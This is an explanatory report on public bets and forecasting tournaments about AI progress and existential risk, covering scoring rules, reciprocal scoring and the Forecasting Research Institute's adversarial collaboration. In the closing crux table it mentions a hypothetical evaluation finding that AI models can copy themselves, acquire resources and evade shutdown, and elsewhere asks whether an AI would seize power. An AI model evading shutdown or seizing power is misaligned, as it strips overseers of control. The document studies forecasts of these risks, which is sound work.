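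Alexander and his opponent bet $100 on whether AI could correctly draw five prompts, including a library scene in stained glass, where a raven perched on a woman's shoulder carries a key in its beak. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced a picture that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen would judge disagreements.

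Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, because he thought Google's Imagen had succeeded with three prompts: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Readers protested. Edwin Chen, the head of the data-labelling company Surge, asked his professional raters to judge the images, and Alexander withdrew the claim after they accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe. Imagen refused to draw people, so the farmer was a robot, and it didn't look much like a farmer. The setting didn't look much like a cathedral either, and the ball was closer to orange than red.

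| Date | Model | Prompts drawn correctly | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern confirming the win |

The grades come from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Even the final grading required a small judgement, as Gwern called the basketball red after allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture.

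The strictness of the raters mattered because the terms required little reliability. If a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten, its chance of at least one success in ten pictures is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Its chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts, which was enough to win the bet, is then about 77%. Alexander came to agree with the raters, and to think that the earlier models had got some scenes right by coincidence. The final model drew all five scenes correctly on the first try.

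Alexander won the bet, but later than he first predicted. According to Surge, the problem remained nineteen months after he had said he expected it to last "a few months". Vitor was wrong about the three-year timeframe. Whether he was also wrong about understanding depends on the auxiliary assumption that only a system with a real model of the world could pass the test. He could now drop that assumption and say the test was too easy. Alexander himself supplied some evidence for this when he asked the winning model for a single picture with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key, and it got some of the details wrong.

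### An economics exam

Around the start of 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT one of his exams and graded it a D. Caplan, who had a long unbroken record of winning public bets, then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Caplan gave it an A on the same exam. He had posted model answers online, which might have been in GPT-4's training data, so he also tried a new exam, and GPT-4 earned another A.

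Caplan had allowed six years, but the jump from D to A took about three months. His grades are more convincing than Alexander's first verdict on Imagen because Caplan was marking against his own interest. An exam bet is limited, though, because a student who gets an A usually has many other abilities that matter to an employer, and a model with the same grade may lack them.

### When events leave a threshold behind

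Caplan's threshold turned out to be much closer than he thought. A threshold can also move out of reach, especially in bets on an AI market crash. In his review of 2025, Marcus predicted that people would remember the year as the peak of the bubble, and added that valuations might rise before they fell. Anyone betting on a crash by the end of 2026 has to decide what level valuations would have to fall below.

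Suppose two people made such a bet in early 2024, when a leading AI company had revenue of $10 billion a year, and defined a crash as revenue below $5 billion. If the company's revenue then grew to $60 billion, an 80% collapse would ruin investors but still leave $12 billion, and the sceptic would lose. Revenue would have to fall by more than 90% for the sceptic to win, so the bet would no longer be a reasonable test of whether the boom would last.

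A threshold relative to the peak, such as a fall of half from the highest revenue so far, stays meaningful as the company grows. But the optimist could lose the bet while the company was still three times as large as in 2024. The relative threshold is fairer if the original claim was that the boom will end badly, and the fixed one is fairer if the claim was that these companies have no real customers.

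### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus also made the most ambitious of these bets, against Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until he left in October 2024. At the end of that year, they agreed on ten tasks, taken from lists Marcus had published as tests of AGI. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

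| Task | What the judges will have to decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Which questions an ordinary viewer could answer |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | How many errors "reliably" allows |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries to New York Times standard, without obvious inventions | Whether one bad article in a hundred matters |
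| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games to try |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whom the brief has to persuade |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's requests | How long to search for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Whose taste counts |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Whose taste counts |
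| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | How to recognise one within months |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Which papers to use |

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing experts, and four as testing the limits of the best people. If the table's order matches that description, a system that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four. The proofs are the most objective of these four. After a mathematician raised concerns, they proposed softening this task to twenty papers that rely only on theorems already in formal libraries, all of which the system must get right. That is still a strict standard, since a system that gets 97% of such papers right has only a 54% chance of getting all twenty.

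Both men have to approve the panel, which has wide discretion and may take months to decide. It will ask whether a task was feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has tried it. This protects Brundage from losing just because nobody saw a market for a task such as writing obituaries with AI, but the judges may have to rule on something no system has done.

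No task officially counts as solved or unsolved until the panel rules. In his review of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of them, "or maybe any". He is a party to the bet and did not say which four he meant, so his count doesn't establish whether any particular task has been solved. The clearest evidence since then is on video games, where GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support Brundage's side, although the judges could reasonably ask for results on commercial games.

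In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* listed related questions about two other tasks. Forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs into formal language by then. Both deadlines are two years later than the bet's. There is also some evidence of progress on proofs. In 2024, Google needed experts to translate the olympiad problems into formal language. A year later, a model from the company Harmonic wrote formal proofs for five of the six problems, according to Epoch AI. Converting someone else's research paper is a different and usually longer task.

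The panel will have to start mostly from its own judgement on the remaining seven tasks. The Nobel-calibre discovery may be the hardest of them to settle on time, because scientists often take decades to agree that a result changed their field.

### What the odds reveal

Brundage gains $2,000 for his charity if he is right and loses $20,000 if he is wrong. If *p* is the probability that AI does eight tasks, he breaks even when:

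2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 20,000 / 22,000 = 0.909

Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%. If all ten tasks were equally hard and independent, he would need to be about 89% sure of each. The bet is attractive to Marcus at any probability below 91%, so readers cannot tell from it whether he thinks Brundage's chance is 80% or 1%. The two added a note to the terms warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

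In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability his expected result is 0.17 × $2,000 − 0.83 × $20,000, a loss of $16,260. There were only 54 forecasters and the figure is old, but it was far below the 91% he needed to break even.

Even Brundage's 91% is less certain than it looks, because both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner only chooses where the $22,000 goes. Suppose that without the bet Brundage would have given his $20,000 to a favourite charity, that Marcus would have given nothing, and that Brundage thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar to his own. Winning is then worth $22,000 to him, losing $17,600, and not betting $20,000. His break-even probability falls to 2,400 / 4,400, or 55%. He may well be more than 91% confident, and the terms describe the bet as a test of views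 he had already stated, but the odds alone don't establish that he is.

Odds are even less informative when the bettors have chosen them to suit both sides. Yudkowsky, who put the chance of gold at 16%, and Christiano, who put it at 8%, could have bet at 12%, with Yudkowsky staking $12 against Christiano's $88. Each would have expected to gain $4 by his own estimate. An outsider who saw only those stakes would learn that one man was above 12% and the other below it. Similarly, Alexander and Vitor's even-money bet shows only that they were on opposite sides of 50%.

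The wait for a payout also distorts prices. When the Manifold market on the olympiad opened in 2022, one trader pushed it down from 58% to 40%. He called the bet a steal but complained that his stake would be locked up for years. Suppose a trader with real money is 95% sure that no AI will win gold within three years, and can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 if she is right is worth 0.95 / 1.05³ = $0.82 to her today. The price could stop there and be misread as a probability of 82%.

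Stakes do give people a reason to think before speaking. Christiano's first reaction in 2021 was that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was completely out of reach. Within a week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he had moved up to 8%, although AI had not advanced in the meantime. He had competed at the olympiad himself, and he blamed his original error on a tendency to overrate how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He made the revision because he had to name a number that someone else could hold him to, and it was a clearer change of mind than any the result produced.

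Losing a bet in public is a less reliable way to change minds. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reports that Michael Vassar, who took the other side, asked how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". Christiano partly addressed this by writing down before the event how much he would update.

People who expect AI to kill everyone will struggle to bet on it at any odds, because they could not collect if they were right. In 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. For Yudkowsky this is also a thirteen-year loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5%, which many people would accept even if they expected to be alive in 2030.

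## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Caplan and Yudkowsky could bet on the end of the world because one of them agreed to pay first. That works for two people betting on one question with a 2030 deadline, but it would be hard to extend to a large group forecasting dozens of dangers up to 2100, a date many of the forecasters won't live to see. Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, took on this harder case in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022.

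The tournament had 169 participants. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were more accurate on short-term questions tended to hold particular views on long-term ones.

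Most of the long-range questions were about danger, and a person can expect AI to change the world without expecting it to cause deaths. But the superforecasters were also sceptical about how much AI would change the world. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070.

### Four stages and three kinds of payment

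*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes how the groups came together, in an account that starts with private forecasts on 59 questions. The tournament went through four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
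4. Teams wrote summaries of their reasoning and read those of other teams before settling their final forecasts.

According to the Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's questions defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. The Black Death probably would not meet that definition of a catastrophe, because it took decades.

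For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers could pay for accuracy with an ordinary scoring rule. For the distant questions, they used other people's forecasts in place of the missing answers. They also paid for written reasons that other participants found persuasive.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the substitute a year before the tournament. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, each forecaster's best guess about the truth is also her best guess about the other group's forecasts.

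They illustrate the danger with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. The forecasters could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, since nobody can gain by changing her answer alone. But if the others know that one of the three always does the modelling, they have to do it too to match her. This assumes that forecasters who do the modelling will reach the same answer.

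Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomised experiment. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. The first two were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

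This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a panel's answers as to predict real outcomes. It is much weaker evidence for questions about 2100, because the panel in the experiment consisted of people known to be good at the kind of short-term question the experiment asked.

The trouble starts when a forecaster thinks that the other group is wrong. In a simplified form of the paper's model, she cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*. If her own belief is *b* and she expects the other group's median to be *m*, she chooses the forecast *f* that minimises

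*α*(*f* − *b*)² + *π*(*f* − *m*)²

which gives

*f* = (*αb* + *πm*) / (*α* + *π*)

A forecaster who puts a risk at 5%, expects the median forecast to be 1%, and gives equal weight to being accurate and winning the prize will report 3%. This doesn't happen in the model because it assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, which makes her best estimates of the truth and the median the same. If both groups share a bias, that assumption fails, and the payments reward people for agreeing on the wrong answer.

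The paper replies that forecasters with strong records are well calibrated, so it would be foolish to expect them to be biased. That argument is reasonable for questions like next month's oil price, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

Private knowledge creates a similar problem. If a forecaster has read an obscure article that the other group has missed, using it could cost her money. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. But large teams do not solve the problem when the private knowledge is an engineer's hunch, formed over years in a laboratory, that she cannot put into words.

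### What they believed about AI

The median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) show a narrower gap for disasters of all kinds combined.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
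| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Their forecasts on AI converged somewhat, but only because the experts lowered their estimates; the superforecasters also became more sceptical. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not.

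The AI experts did change their minds on one question, about the cost of the most expensive AI training run. They cut their median forecast for 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million, much closer to the superforecasters' median. Few experts answered optional questions like this one, so the change may come from a handful of people. They were probably persuaded towards a less accurate forecast, since the superforecasters' median for 2024 was only $35 million, and by the summer of 2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

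### Why so few minds changed

Some participants blamed the format. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements that written comments could not resolve. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have concentrated on a few cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability.

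McCluskey also doubted the participants' expertise, because he met nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he talked to. Many superforecasters suspected that the latest progress was more of the same hype that had disappointed people before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. He referred them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The organisers divided people into teams, so he saw only a small part of the tournament, and his account is weaker evidence about the rest.

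Better arguments about the speed of progress might not have closed the gap. When asked to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median forecast for extinction from 0.38% to only 1%, still a third of the AI experts' figure. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been about what happens after AGI arrives.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* offers the less flattering explanation that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The gap between their near-term and long-term forecasts also has an innocent explanation, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should expect the near future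 to look fairly normal. Their overestimate of other people's worry is harder to excuse, because participants had a financial reason to predict each other's views accurately.

The expert group's makeup and dropout rate are also good reasons not to treat 3% as the view of AI experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and speculated that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

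The estimates themselves are uncertain. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But even an effect one ten-thousandth as large would change the estimates by a factor of 100, far more than the eightfold gap between the groups. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director concedes that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the estimates themselves, since both groups answered in the same format.

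### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions, out of a total it counts as 172, presumably because many of the original 59 had several parts. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose average was at about the third percentile of participants. But the typical participant was no more accurate than simple forecasts that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved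 accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change forecast but not the trend forecast.

This near-equality hides two large errors in opposite directions. On AI, every group underestimated progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
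| MATH | Competition mathematics for school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The tournament's forecasters had some warning that they might underestimate AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in mid-2021, in which forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. The tournament's participants made the same mistake on both tests.

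Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2.2 and 3.7 on each test. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts as forecasters of AI progress, but this overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. All four reflect the rapid improvement of large language models, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result.

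Both the superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

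Specialists in both AI and climate expected more from the technology than the generalists did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on AI but less accurate on climate. The specialists' overestimate of hydrogen is evidence against any claim by optimists that the AI results prove forecasters are too cautious about technology.

### Two scores for one gold medal

The olympiad result is the most extreme of the four and best shows how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The experts' forecast of 8.6% was close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky, while the superforecasters' 2.3% was far below it. On both scores, closer to zero is better.

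| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | AI experts (8.6%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given the gold | 0.955 | 0.835 | 0.119 |
| Logarithmic score, given the gold | −3.77 | −2.45 | 1.32 |
| Brier score, had there been no gold | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score, had there been no gold | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |

The experts score better under both rules, but the size of their lead differs. For scale, forecasting 100% instead of 50% for something that happens improves the Brier score by 0.25 and the logarithmic score by 0.69. The gap between the groups is about half of that improvement on the Brier score and almost twice as large on the logarithmic score.

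The logarithmic gap is larger because it depends on the ratio between the two forecasts, and the experts had given the gold 3.7 times as much probability. That ratio is the better guide for deciding whose view to believe. It matters even more for extinction, where the forecasts are 0.38% and 3% and the Brier scores would barely differ. But the logarithmic score is also more fragile. If a group whose members could not tell 0.1% from 2% had put the olympiad at 0.1% instead of 2%, its score would have fallen from −3.91 to −6.91.

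The medal also shows how reciprocal scoring can reward a shared bias. If participants had been paid according to their squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%, someone who gave gold a 50% chance would have had a penalty of 0.23, and someone who repeated the 2.3% would have had none. Scored against what happened, their penalties would have been 0.25 and 0.95. Reciprocal scoring would have paid more for the less accurate forecast, and nobody could have known until July 2025.

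### Does a good short-term record carry over?

The two groups' short-term records in the tournament are nearly the same, so we can't use them to choose between the groups' forecasts for 2100. Even if skill on near questions carried over fully to distant ones, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations would be too small to decide between 0.38% and 3%.

The institute therefore also compared each individual's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not notably more or less worried than the rest. With about 160 people, only a correlation stronger than roughly 0.16 in either direction would be distinguishable from zero, so the comparison could have missed a weak link.

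Participants who gave lower estimates of risk have so far been no more accurate when their forecasts are checked against real outcomes. Before these results, the tournament had seemed to offer some support for the lower estimates, because the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If that skill indicates good judgement, their views deserve extra weight. A simpler explanation is that superforecasters were in the majority and mostly gave low numbers, so anyone who had a low estimate and assumed that others thought alike would have predicted the group well.

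The lack of a correlation does not prove that short-term forecasting skill is useless for distant questions. If it carried over strongly, and 38 questions were enough to measure it, we would expect the most accurate people to lean towards the better-founded view of the risk. They don't lean either way, so at least one of those conditions probably fails, but we can't determine which from these data.

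There are reasons to doubt both. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, so simple rules did well, as could a forecaster who knew how often things had happened in the past. No such frequency exists for AI that surpasses human beings. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the two groups mostly agreed where there was clear past data, as on global warming and declarations of health emergencies, and disagreed about things that had never happened. The superforecasters had also earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasts of existential risk would be worth having even if they helped only with planning one to five years ahead.

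The experts did better on the AI questions, which are arguably the relevant ones. This is a fair reason to trust them more about the next benchmark, but a weaker reason to trust them more about extinction, because the superforecasters' low estimates of that risk did not depend mainly on expecting slow AI progress.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle the matter either. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03. A person who had trusted both groups equally would raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.7%. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be alive to use the stronger evidence, a ratio of about 8 in favour of the experts.

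The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts as forecasters of AI by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91). Neither answer would be much evidence about whether AGI is dangerous, and in its next study the institute looked for questions whose answers would be.

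## An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a joint project between people who disagree and who settle in advance what would count as evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Eleven thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other eleven were seriously worried that it would. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

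The participants the study calls sceptics doubted the danger of AI more than its power. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, compared with 10% for the concerned group.

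### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited the sceptics from its 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

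The format addressed several complaints about the tournament. Participants worked on one main question instead of 59. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view before proposing cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

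By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The sceptics' arguments explain little of this, because three of the six said they had changed their forecasts because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% although its median rose.

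Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap:

- The two groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things over the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters more basic than AI, such as which kinds of argument to trust.

The survey at the end of the project counts against the first explanation. The sceptics wrote that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, the concerned participants listed the same three. The sceptics did about as well, reporting the concerned participants' arguments that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem) and that developers have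 incentives to be careless.

The report calls this "moderate evidence" in its main text and "strong evidence" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer because the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, a person can repeat an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

### What an answer is worth

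To test whether expectations for 2030 drove the dispute, the participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. They estimated how likely an event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

Let *p* be a person's current probability of catastrophe, *c* her probability that the crux event happens, and *p*₁ her probability of catastrophe if it does. Her probability if the event does not happen, *p*₀, follows from the other three, because today's forecast has to equal the weighted average of the two later ones:

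*p* = *c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

The value of information measures how much she expects to learn from the answer. It builds on the logarithmic score. If she moves from *p* to a new forecast *p*′, and *p*′ is the right probability, her expected score improves by

*G*(*p* → *p*′) = *p*′ log(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers:

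value of information = *c* × *G*(*p* → *p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *G*(*p* → *p*₀)

The logarithms matter because many of the forecasts are tiny. The researchers wanted a move from 0.1% to 0.2% to count for more than a difference of a tenth of a percentage point normally would.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with one concerned person and one sceptic, who each consider an event with a 20% probability. The last three rows use the formula with base-10 logarithms.

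| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Value of a perfect oracle | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Crux as a share of the oracle | 5% | 9.5% |

For the concerned person, the event is good news, such as a breakthrough in safety research. Moving from 25% to 6.2% if it happens is worth 0.0536, and moving to 29.7% if it doesn't is worth 0.0025, so the average is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. The oracle would tell her whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most any question could reveal. The sceptic gets a larger share of the oracle's total value, but that total is much smaller because someone at 1% is already nearly sure of the answer.

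The researchers chose these numbers to match the typical participant's own best question, so half of each group had a question on the list worth at least 5% to 10% as much as an oracle. But no single question that resolves by 2030 was worth that much to the median member of either group.

A low starting forecast also limits how far someone can expect evidence to move them. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

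### The questions each side found informative

The table gives median answers to five of the questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not average out as one person's forecasts would.

| Event by 2030 | Probability of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it does not |
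|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
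| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. To the median sceptic, a change among superforecasters was worth 1.15% as much as an oracle, and a change among alignment researchers was worth nothing. For the concerned group, the figures were 0.43% and 2.43%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that strong new evidence had appeared. That reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't identify the evidence, so neither group can look for it.

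The two groups' other leading questions barely overlapped. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment and about war between major powers. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether an AI would seize power or influence in the real world. Investigating one group's uncertainties would often not help resolve the other's.

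### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer together. The study's second measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which an answer should narrow the distance between two forecasts. For forecasts *a* and *b*, the distance is what each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right, or *G*(*a* → *b*) + *G*(*b* → *a*). This simplifies to

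*D*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × [log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*b*/(1 − *b*))]

and the measure is the distance now minus the expected distance after the answer:

value of discrimination = *D*(*a*, *b*) − [*c* × *D*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

The two people usually disagree about *c*, so the researchers multiply the pair's odds together and take the square root. A question with a positive value is a convergent crux, which should bring the pair closer, and one with a negative value is a divergent crux, which should push them apart.

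The question about METR's tests was the strongest convergent crux. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of the eleven sceptics with the eleven concerned participants, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The runner-up was best for seven pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking by share of disagreement removed was a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

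| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%. The distance between them is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a finding and 0.401 without one. The expected distance is therefore about 0.466, a fall of just over 5%. In percentage points, weighting the two gaps gives about 21.7, one point less than today. (The report gives 21.48, which it gets by taking 5.35% off 22.7.)

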